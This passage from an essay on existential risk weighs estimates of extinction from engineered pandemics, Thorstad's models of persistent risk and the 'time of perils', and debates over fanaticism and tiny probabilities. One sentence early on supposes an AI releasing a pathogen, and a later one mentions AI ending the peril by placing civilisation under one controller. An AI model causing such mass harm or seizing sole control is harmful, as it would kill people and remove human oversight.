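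It is hard to know whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some of the tournament's experts for their interest in existential risk. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years. The experts' overall estimates are also hard to reconcile with their median forecasts of how many biological attacks would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, which were zero for both state and non-state attackers. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates to specific scenarios, or may have had in mind scenarios the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

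The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts, from May and June 2026, for any AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These catastrophes need not involve biology or end in extinction, so the figures do not replace those from 2022.

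Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) is higher than any of the biological estimates discussed so far. He put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within the next century at one in 30, or about 3%. If the chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths stayed at 1.5% a year, about one in 45 such epidemics would have to end in existential catastrophe to produce that figure. At 0.3% a year, one in nine would have to. Ord could reasonably expect the yearly risk to rise far above either figure, but his estimate would then depend mostly on technology that does not exist yet.

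In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) searched Ord's chapter for an argument supporting the estimate of one in 30 and found none. Ord describes a series of leaks from high-security laboratories, for example, and concludes that even the best precautions are too weak for pathogens that could cause a pandemic like that of 1918. Thorstad replies that nobody thinks such a pandemic has anything like a one in 30 chance of permanently ending civilisation. Gryphon Scientific's thousand-page report on gain-of-function research modelled at most 80 million deaths and never mentioned existential risk.

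Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Ord's account of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ord says that at its height the programme employed 9,000 scientists and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tonnes of smallpox. He does not add that, according to an expert Thorstad quotes, it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle. Ord also asks what will happen once members of a group like Aum Shinrikyo can start a pandemic. Thorstad replies that asking this question does not amount to an argument. He also disputes Ord's claim, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie also make, that Aum wanted to destroy humanity.

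One reader objected that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that there could be no empirical evidence of this in advance even if it were certain. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers safety from the lack of evidence, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the risk either. Thorstad gives good reasons to distrust the estimate of one in 30, and he has criticised Millett and Snyder-Beattie's much lower estimates on the same grounds. But showing that an estimate lacks support does not show that the true risk is smaller. Decision-makers are left with estimates ranging from a few per cent to well under one in 10,000.

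### Counting only people alive now

Over most of that range, the argument for putting extinction first depends on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they ignore the distant future. They base this on the cost-benefit analysis that officials already apply to road safety and pollution, which values a small reduction in a person's risk of death at what people are willing to pay for it.

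They describe a set of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and, they estimate, lower the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If such a catastrophe would kill everyone, a 0.1-point reduction would save about 340,000 American lives on average, at around $1.2 million each. American agencies commonly value saving a life at more than $10 million. The measures would therefore be worth the money even if they achieved only an eighth of the assumed reduction, and even counting only American lives.

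The weak point in the argument is again the probability. A programme can't lower a risk by 0.1 percentage points if the risk is smaller than that, and the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at only 0.01%. Shulman and Thornley also consider other dangers, including nuclear war and AI, but their argument depends on estimates closer to Ord's than to the superforecasters'.

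Shulman and Thornley also see a political advantage in leaving future generations out of the calculation. If 10^16 future lives count, a government ought to accept almost any hardship for living people in return for a slightly lower risk of extinction. Voters would not accept that, and Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government shouldn't force it on them. Cost-benefit analysis that counts only living people limits the spending. It might not justify building a refuge that saves a few hundred people, but they suggest that citizens would willingly pay a modest amount for the sake of future generations, which could fund some cheap measures of that kind.

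Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law gives another reason to concentrate on the worst attacks, even if we don't count future people. If attacks ten times as large are a third as common, they still cause about three times as many expected deaths. Most of the expected deaths then come from the rarest and largest attacks. If the power law continues far beyond anything in the record, a government that wanted only to protect its living citizens would have reason to worry more about a huge attack than about small, frequent ones.

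But the largest attacks need not be the ones that kill everybody. The tournament forecasts can be turned into expected deaths by assuming a population of eight billion. On the superforecasters' medians, extinction from engineered pathogens accounts for about 800,000 expected deaths by 2100, while catastrophes that humanity survives account for at least six million. On the biorisk experts' medians, extinction accounts for 80 million and lesser catastrophes for at least 16 million. So if only living people count, extinction dominates on the experts' figures but not on the superforecasters'. On Bostrom's count it dominates on both, because even a one in 10,000 chance of losing 10^16 lives is worth a trillion of them. (Whether anyone should act on such a product when the chance is far smaller still is a separate dispute.)

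### Catastrophes that shrink the future

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of humanity would eventually restore the population. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept that future lives count equally and that most lives lie in the future, but they object to this assumption about population.

Suppose a nuclear war kills half of the world's people and destroys half of its factories, houses and other capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages and wealth per person stay the same. In standard economic models, parents decide how many children to have based on their own wages and wealth, not the size of the world economy. The survivors would therefore have as many children as they would have had without the war. The population could keep growing, but it would always be half of what it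 would otherwise have been, so the war would have removed half of all future lives as well as half of the present ones.

Applying this to Parfit's example reverses his conclusion. If a war killed 99% of people and destroyed 99% of capital, and the population stayed forever at 1% of what it would otherwise have been, the war would already have eliminated 99% of the future. Killing the last survivors would eliminate only the remaining 1%.

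Alexandrie and Eden compare disasters by dividing the share of lives lost in the long run by the share lost in the short run. For extinction the ratio is 1, because everyone is lost in both the short and the long run. If smaller disasters always had ratios below 1, a donor who cared about the long run should prioritize preventing extinction. This assumes that governments already divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of present lives. Without that assumption, a cheap way of preventing smaller disasters could be a better use of the donor's money, even if those disasters had a low ratio.

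The war that destroys people and capital equally also has a ratio of 1. A disaster that kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact, such as a pandemic, can have a higher ratio. Labour becomes scarce and wages rise, so time spent raising children costs parents more in lost earnings. Because of this effect, in one widely used model a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people leads to an even larger loss in the long run. The ratio peaks at just under 2.4, for a disaster that kills about 35%. Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into these numbers, which they offer only to show that a ratio above 1 is possible.

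The older model of Thomas Malthus does support Parfit. Land and other natural resources limit the population in this model, so the survivors of a disaster have more resources each and raise larger families until the population recovers. But permanently increasing the supply of resources would then permanently increase the population too, so saving lives, including by preventing extinction, would not be the only way to have an enormous effect on the number of future people.

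Alexandrie and Eden illustrate how strange the results can be. Saving a life with mosquito nets costs about $5,000, and they estimate that providing that person with an average share of the world's capital would cost another $40,000. If the extra person raised the population by the same proportion permanently, $100 spent this way would add about 2.75 × 10^11 future lives, assuming 10^24 lives in all. That is roughly a thousand times an earlier estimate for $100 spent on biosecurity. They do not recommend the scheme, which requires one model of fertility to hold for as long as humanity lasts.

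That requirement is also the main weakness of their objection to Parfit. Economic models of fertility describe a few generations reasonably well, but Parfit's argument covers millions of years. Over that time, even a slight tendency for small populations to grow faster would close the gap. Europe recovered from the Black Death within about two centuries, although land limited its population then. Today fertility is below replacement in most rich and middle-income countries, and nobody can say with confidence what would bring the population back up, or whether it would stop at the same level. Parfit's conclusion is still plausible, but it needs evidence about recovery that he did not give.

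In practice, efforts to prevent extinction and lesser disasters are also harder to separate than the comparison suggests. Better disease surveillance lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills 1% of people, one that kills 35% and one that kills everybody. Even if extinction and lesser disasters are equally important in the long run, much of the same work would protect against both.

### Lasting harm without a catastrophe

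Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) challenges "maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting for the general good should try to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. In the essay's main example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons, and there is a 1% risk that they will use them to kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but would also make society permanently less diverse and more authoritarian, lowering the value of the future by 5%.

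If the future without a world government is worth 100 provided no catastrophe occurs, a 1% risk of catastrophe lowers its expected value to 99. With a world government, the future is certain to be worth 95. Removing the risk adds 1, but the damage to everything afterwards subtracts 5, so the world government lowers the expected value by 4. Someone following maxipok would still choose the world government, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

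Bostrom's rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either extremely good or almost worthless. The only important thing anyone could do then would be to move the world from the worthless group to the good one. He has suggested that this division may be roughly right, since many reasonably good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible one. Forethought doubts this, because a permanent dictator could learn what was morally best and not care, or could avoid finding out. Different groups might also divide up the available resources and some might use their share well and others badly, so the result could fall anywhere between worthless and ideal.

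The example depends on the damage lasting as long as humanity does. If humanity lasted a million years but people overthrew or reformed the world government after 500, a 5% loss during those centuries would lower the value of the whole future by only 0.0025%. Preventing a 1% risk of extinction would then be worth 400 times as much. Forethought replies that decisions made this century could last, especially if advanced AI makes it possible to fix values and institutions in place. That is much harder to establish than the permanence of extinction, which needs no institution to maintain it. But the two considerations balance if the loss is permanent in only about one case in five.

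## Whether a risk that never ends lowers the value of reducing it

The case for spending heavily on preventing extinction assumes that humanity will have a very long future if it escapes one catastrophe. Premise 4 suggests that it won't. If attackers always get another try, catastrophe looks inevitable, because a civilisation that survives this century's attempts still has to survive the next century's. On average such a civilisation will not last long, so preventing any single catastrophe saves only a short future and is worth less.

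Thorstad measures this effect in *High risk, low reward* (2023). The basic model comes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, as Thorstad acknowledges in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

### Why the level of risk cancels out

In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk, r, of a catastrophe that ends everything. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is v times the sum of (1 − r)^i over all centuries, or v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth 4v if the risk is 20% a century and 999v if it is 0.1%.

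Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later centuries, or v/r in total. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv.

The r cancels out. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but proportionately less future to save. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v. If ten billion people are alive throughout the century, removing a trillionth of the risk would be worth about one year of one person's life, and lifting a few people out of poverty might well do more good.

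Comparing relative cuts may be a mistake, since halving a risk of 20% is probably harder than halving one of 2%. If f is instead an absolute reduction, the cut is worth fv/r, so the higher someone thinks the risk is, the less they should value the cut. Reducing this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 0.005v if it is 20%.

On these assumptions, the expected number of future lives is far below Bostrom's 10^16. Thorstad calculates that with a risk of 20% a century, a population of one billion has an expected future of about four billion lives. Reducing this century's risk by one chance in a hundred million is then worth about 50 lives, compared with a hundred million on Bostrom's figure.

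A constant risk of 20% a century has the same effect as discounting future lives by about 0.2% a year. Even this low rate reduces the expected value of lives a million years from now to almost nothing. Applying it doesn't require caring less about future people.

### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries might hold more people, or happier ones. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, a relative cut in this century's risk is worth fv/r. If value grows with the square of the number, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r^2. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut, including an even more optimistic case in which value grows with the cube.

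| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v | 73,505v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v | 75 million v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | 5 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth in the value of future centuries makes reducing risk more valuable at every level of risk, but the effect is far larger when risk is low, because humanity is then likely to reach the centuries that are worth the most. If the risk is permanently 20%, the value of reducing it is modest even with rapid growth.

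Cubic growth could come from settling space in every direction at a constant speed. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity starts doing this in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. Under these assumptions, spending on reducing extinction risk does more good than spending on global health if the risk is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad changes the model so that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before travelling five light-years to the next, and the threshold falls to about 0.15%.

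He also cites a demographic projection in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and at most about thirty billion more people are ever born. Nobody can forecast fertility over such a long time, but the same doubt applies to forecasts of endless growth.

If the risk in every century falls by a fraction f, the gain is v/r × f/(1 − f), where v is the value of one century and r is the original risk per century. When r is 20%, a permanent 10% cut lowers the risk to 18% and is worth five-ninths as much as one century. A permanent 90% cut is worth as much as 45 centuries. Humanity would still face a 2% risk every century, but would survive 49 centuries on average instead of four.

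### The time of perils

All these results assume that the danger never ends. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations enter a "time of perils" when they discover powerful technologies. Some survive by learning to limit what people do with them, while others perish. Applied to humanity, the hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries.

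Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, starting with this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level s. Once humanity is safe, its future is worth S = v(1 − s)/s. A relative cut of f in this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1)S.

The first part is the gain during the perilous centuries, which is at most fv. The second is the gain from being more likely to reach safety, which equals the product of the extra chance of surviving this century (fr), the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries, and the value of the safe future.

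For example, suppose a risk of 20% a century eventually falls to 0.01%, after which the future is worth 9,999v. A 10% relative cut in this century's risk adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving the century. If the peril lasts two centuries, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the second, so the cut is worth about 160v. If the peril lasts twenty centuries, the chance of surviving the other nineteen is only 1.4%, so the cut is worth about 3v. If the peril never ends, the cut is worth 0.1v.

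| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

(One sentence in the draft of *High risk, low reward* gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16v.)

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect long lives if they survive that period. The first should put a lot of effort into staying alive. The second has practically no chance of surviving the year, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

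A short period of peril also partly supports the intuition that bigger risks deserve more attention. The expression r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r is 1/N, so if the peril lasts two centuries, a given relative cut in risk becomes more valuable as the risk rises, up to 50% a century. If the peril lasts twenty centuries, the cut is most valuable when the risk is 5% a century and becomes less valuable as the risk rises further.

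### Adding the other risks to the biosecurity estimate

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of the cost of saving a life-year through biosecurity leave out *background risk*, the existential risk that remains when one source is reduced. Better health systems would not prevent a nuclear war, for example, and such a war could still end the future they had saved.

Thorstad splits the total risk r into a biological part, b, and everything else. Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century. If the programme permanently cuts the biological risk by 1%, it adds 10^12 × 0.01b/(r(r − 0.01b)) life-years. If the cut lasts only this century, it adds 10^12 × 0.01b/r.

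On the highest survey estimate, b is 2% a century. With a total risk of 20%, the permanent cut adds about five billion life-years, so the $250 billion programme costs about $50 per life-year instead of 12.5 cents. The table applies his formulas to all three sets of estimates, without discounting.

| Basis of the estimate | Original cost per life-year | Total risk 20%, permanent cut | Total risk 20%, cut this century only | Total risk 1%, cut this century only |
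|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Pathogen research | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |
| Power law | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

(The upper figures for the survey are ten times Thorstad's, because his table takes the survey's low estimate as 0.5% when it was 0.05%. His table also prints $13 where the formula gives $25. In that column the biological risk cannot exceed the total of 1%, so the calculation caps it there.)

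The columns for this century only are probably the fairer comparison, since the $250 billion pays for a single century of the programme. Hardly any of the recalculated figures beat Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 per life-year, which is roughly what the best global health charities achieve. Many still meet the $100,000 standard that rich countries use for their own health spending, so biosecurity is not a waste of money, but the figures no longer support the claim that reducing extinction risk is far better value than other spending.

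In a footnote, Thorstad also criticizes Millett and Snyder-Beattie for estimating the risk and the size of the future separately and then multiplying them. A world with a higher risk has a shorter expected future, so a high estimate of one should come with a low estimate of the other.

### What could end the peril

Goetz considered several ways his argument might fail. The most familiar is that humanity could settle other planets faster than destruction can spread. He objected that people might learn to make the Sun explode, and that disasters on different planets would be linked, since a disease could travel between them and an attack on one could provoke retaliation against another. He also thought that dangers could multiply exponentially, while the speed of light limited how fast anyone could flee.

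His point about links between planets is serious, though his exploding suns are speculation. Thorstad develops the point by separating natural risks from those people create. Asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, so a colony on Mars would be good protection against them. But Ord puts all natural existential risk at one in 10,000 over the next century, and total existential risk at one in six. Attackers who could kill everyone on Earth could probably send their pathogen to Mars too. Settlements many light-years apart might have years of warning, but building them would take many millennia, and at a risk of 20% a century humanity would almost certainly not survive that long.

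If technology stopped changing, defenders might also eventually develop lasting defences against every threat. Goetz doubted that any defence would be reliable enough, and he worried that people with nothing left to discover would start more wars out of boredom, as he believed medieval nobles had. A better reason for doubt is that a safe world would need good defences against every one-success technology. Even a perfect defence against pathogens would not reduce the background risk from everything else.

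Ending conflict would help for as long as the peace lasted. Goetz noted that many people expected steady progress towards peace just before the First World War, and he argued that peaceful groups would lose out to aggressive ones. Peace between states would also not remove accidents or the apocalyptic residual. Goetz did not expect people to become more careful if they lived much longer, because someone who could live for a million years would have far more to lose both from a reckless gamble and from the enemy it was meant to defeat.

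Sagan and Ord hope that greater wisdom will reduce the risk. Ord suggests that humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals stay much the same. Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. Even if a country with a twentieth of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction.

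That limit is less firm than it looks, because twenty times as much reason to act could lead to much more or much less than a twentyfold reduction in risk. For example, uniting two rivals would remove the danger of a first strike but would do little to stop a small group with a pathogen.

Any institution that kept the risk low would have to last. Thorstad calculates that if one generation runs a 10% risk, about a hundred thousand others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Each generation would suffer only a small part of the harm of extinction, and none could punish its successors for being careless. Ord has proposed a constitution for humanity that would set a fixed total risk for all generations, with each generation's share smaller than the last. If they kept to it, the risks would have a finite sum, which indefinite survival requires. But the people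 who adopted the constitution would have no way to enforce it on people born thousands of years later.

Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument one of the best arguments for a time of perils. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, producing consumer goods raises existential risk and producing safety lowers it. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they move workers into safety. The risk rises at first and then falls towards zero.

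Thorstad objects that the danger from bioterrorism comes from technology, not consumption, and that extra workers cannot always make society safer. For instance, full protection from asteroids would need a way to deflect them, but somebody could use the same method to aim one at the Earth. The model also assumes that society divides its resources as well as possible, while real governments tend to leave global problems to each other. The later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner makes the risk depend on technology, which partly answers the first objection, but it does not show that governments will spend enough.

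Goetz's last possibility was a single power in charge of everything. He disliked the idea so much that he almost preferred 34 million good years followed by extinction, and he advised delaying it as long as possible because such a power would be hard to remove. *High risk, low reward* mentions that advanced AI might end the peril by putting civilisation under one controller, but does not pursue the question. This is a significant gap because several of Thorstad's critics think AI is the most likely route to safety.

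### How much chance of safety is enough

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán extends Thorstad's models by letting the risk change from year to year and a measure's effects last for any length of time. In one example, the risk is about 20% over the next century and 0.01% a year after that, until the world ends in 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's.

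The results vary enormously with the assumptions. A measure that lowers the risk by one part in 10,000 for five years is worth about four hours of today's world if risk and value stay constant, about three days if there is a time of perils, and about 55,000 years if value also grows cubically. Adding a second period of peril following the first lowers the value by only about a fifth under the report's default settings. Muñoz Morán doubts that many measures would last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have done the same thing later anyway. The report also warns against relying on any particular number, since there is so little data to fit.

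If nobody knows which assumptions are right, the expected value has to include all of them, and this is the basis of the main reply to Thorstad. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if the other 99% of the probability goes to models in which little is at stake. (He allows for an exception if some equally large danger cancels the gain.)

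In the earlier example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the peril lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, and a 99% chance that the peril never ends. The 10% cut is then worth 0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 1.7v. The unlikely safe future accounts for 94% of that value, and would account for more than half at any probability above about one in 1,600.

Uncertainty about the risk doesn't have this effect on its own. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% for ever or 0.01% for ever, the 10% cut is worth 0.1v in both cases, and so 0.1v overall. This is because a higher permanent risk gives the cut more danger to prevent but leaves less future to save, and the two effects cancel out. The reply works only if there is a real chance that the risk is high now and will be low later.

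Ord thinks there is such a chance. In comments on Thorstad's paper, he pointed out that the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so very low risks occur in nature. A 1 in 400 chance that humanity lasts as long would alone give an expected future of 1.25 million years, about what Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because nautiluses cannot invent dangerous technologies. Ord also noted that he had already made Thorstad's main point in *The Precipice*. If the risk stays high, he wrote, the benefit of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to "just large".

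The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) quantifies the same reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He supposes a 10% chance that a nearly risk-free state is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill us before we reached it. Preventing a catastrophe is then a hundredth as valuable as it would be if safety were guaranteed. This reduction hardly matters if, like the essay, one starts from an estimate of 10^52 future people.

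Whether the risk ever ends matters much more when the estimate assumes a smaller future. Dividing Millett and Snyder-Beattie's benefits by a hundred raises their lowest cost estimate from 12.5 cents to $12.50 per life-year, which is still better value than the best health charities. It raises their highest estimate from $1,600 to $160,000, which is worse value than most hospital treatments that rich countries pay for.

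The essay also argues that a doomed civilisation could still create enormous value before it ended, perhaps by running vast numbers of happy digital minds. This assumes very rapid growth, which would have to come soon if the risk stayed at 20% a century.

Thorstad answered both critics in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He objects that they assign the safe future a substantial probability without giving much evidence for it. Anyone can invent a scenario with huge stakes. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and he would give it a probability below 10^−100.

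He also breaks the time of perils into four claims: the risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of ten thousand or more, and it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years. The worked example assumes a smaller fall, but a similar calculation applies. If the first claim is granted and each of the others has a 30% chance of being true given the ones before it, the safe future has a probability of 2.7% and adds 4.3v. If each has only a 5% chance, it adds 0.02v, which is less than the cut is worth in a world of endless peril.

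Chappell replied that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He finds it stranger that Thorstad is so confident, particularly about how little space settlement or AI might achieve in the next two thousand years. He has a point about the carols, because nobody has any reason to expect them, whereas people have strong reasons to want a safer world and will presumably keep looking for ways to build one. That makes it hard to justify a probability as low as one in 1,600. But people may not find the safety they want, and a claim about the next million years needs more support than either critic gives it.

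One reader of Chappell's essay objected that giving a very long future a decent chance seems to require absurd confidence about distant centuries. If the risk halved every century, for instance, it would soon be far smaller than anyone could justify. The reader withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk can fall much more slowly. Suppose it is one in two in the second century, one in three in the third, and one in N in the Nth. The chance of surviving N centuries is then 1/N. Extinction is eventually certain because the sum of these risks grows without limit. But the average number of centuries humanity survives is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which also grows without limit. Near-certain catastrophe over a long enough span, as in premise 4, is therefore compatible with an enormous expected future.

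A commenter on the Bentham's Bulldog essay points out that the case for action used to need only a dangerous technology and a large future, but now also needs some development that will make every such danger almost disappear. This affects what is worth funding. In the worked example, shortening the peril from twenty centuries to two would raise the value of the whole future from about 119v to about 6,400v, while the 10% cut in this century's risk adds only 3v if the peril lasts twenty centuries.

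## Whether very small probabilities should decide what we do

In Chappell's reply to Thorstad, nearly all the value of reducing risk comes from a safe future that may have only a 1% chance of being possible. A 1% chance is not especially small, but the same calculation works with one in a trillion if the future is large enough. Many people who multiply probabilities by values in everyday decisions stop trusting the method long before the probabilities get that small.

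Pascal's mugging is the usual illustration of the worry about letting very small probabilities decide what we do. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who presented it as an unsolved puzzle. Bostrom retold it in 2009 as a conversation between a mugger and the philosopher Blaise Pascal. The mugger has no weapon, so he offers to use magical powers to give Pascal extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will deliver. If the mugger promises a hundred quadrillion days, the expected gain is a hundred days, which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal lowers his estimate, the mugger can promise more days.

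Pascal could answer that bigger promises are less believable. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, a bigger promise never makes the deal better. This is a good reply to a mugger whose only evidence is his word, but it doesn't help when something other than the size of the promise determines the probability.

*Fanaticism* is the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough gain or loss outweighs a modest one that is certain. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) states the view for gains: for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. Ranking options by expected value implies this whenever there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, because V only has to be larger than v/ε.

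In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Even if that chance is one in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value.

The same reasoning applies to losses. Bostrom counts 10^16 future lives, so lowering the probability of extinction by one in a quadrillion is worth ten lives in expectation. By this reasoning, a hospital that could achieve that reduction by letting nine patients die should do so.

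### Fifty thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that replacing expected value with another theory is not enough to avoid the problem. In the paper's story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a tenth of a per cent.

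Each exchange looks worth making. But after 693 of them the ticket will probably fail, and after 50,000 it offers 10^50,000 years of life with less than one chance in 10^21 of working. The person, who could have had a year of life for certain, will almost certainly die that night.

There are three possible responses, and each has a drawback. The first is to refuse one of the exchanges, which Beckstead and Thomas call *timidity*. This means that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. The second is to accept the last ticket, which is *recklessness*, nearly the same thing as fanaticism. The third is to deny *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

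If a big enough payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability, then we can start with a certain payoff and move in small steps, each an improvement, to a payoff with any probability above zero, however tiny. By transitivity, and without relying on expected value, the final gamble is better than the certain payoff.

The simplest way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose 10^10 extra years of happy life would already bring someone very close to the ceiling, and they must choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The timid person has to choose the first, because the extra second of misery matters more to them than all the extra happy years.

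Timidity also conflicts with some apparently obvious improvements. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. They change the gamble so that 99% of successes save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save 999. Each later change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After a thousand changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people, and otherwise nobody is saved. Each change looks like a clear gain, yet a timid theory may imply that the final gamble is no better than the original.

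A ceiling on value also makes the importance of our actions depend on distant events. If the universe already contains enough good lives to bring its value near the limit, helping the world's poor adds almost nothing to that value. Preventing human extinction would matter less if other civilisations were flourishing in remote galaxies, even though we could never meet them.

Recklessness has its own problems, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with the St Petersburg gamble. It offers a one in two chance of 2 units of value, a one in four chance of 4, a one in eight chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Judged by expected value, the player should give up whatever prize they win for another go.

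A reckless person should also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff, however certain. This matters for premise 5. Someone who puts preventing extinction first because it would save 10^16 lives would have to abandon that cause for any scheme with a tiny chance of producing infinitely many lives. Fanaticism would therefore not reliably make engineered pathogens the top priority, and might lead to a focus on theology or exotic physics instead.

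### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse. He thinks people's intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are good evidence that people neglect risks they should take seriously, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to dismiss a chance of one in 10^100.

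His first positive argument is a version of the devil's trades, and he admits that some readers will refuse a trade. He shows that if multiplying all the stakes by the same number never changes which of two gambles is better, someone who refuses a trade at one level of stakes has to refuse it at every level. They must then accept that, for some two probabilities, however close together, even a tiny benefit at the higher one beats an astronomical benefit at the lower one. They can avoid this only by letting the ranking change with the scale, so that a gamble worth taking for ten lives might not be worth taking if all the stakes were a thousand times larger.

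Wilkinson's last arguments concern events that nobody can affect, such as the history of ancient Egypt. They rely on *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose someone is choosing between a safe gain and a long shot, and is extremely unsure how much good and bad the past contained. If that uncertainty is wide enough, the long shot can give the world as a whole a better chance of reaching every level of total value, so it is the better option.

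An opponent of fanaticism would reject the same long shot if they knew the facts about the past, so their choice would depend on how much archaeology they had read. They might even know in advance that they would prefer the safe gain whatever archaeologists found, and still have to choose the long shot until they learned the findings.

Rejecting fanaticism has these real drawbacks, but Beckstead and Thomas show that accepting it has some too. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel answers them by treating decision theory as a tool that people can set aside when it gives bad results, as it does when values are huge. This is a reasonable way to respond to the devil case, but it gives little help to a government that has to decide whether 10^16 future lives is too large a number for the tool.

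### Ignoring small chances

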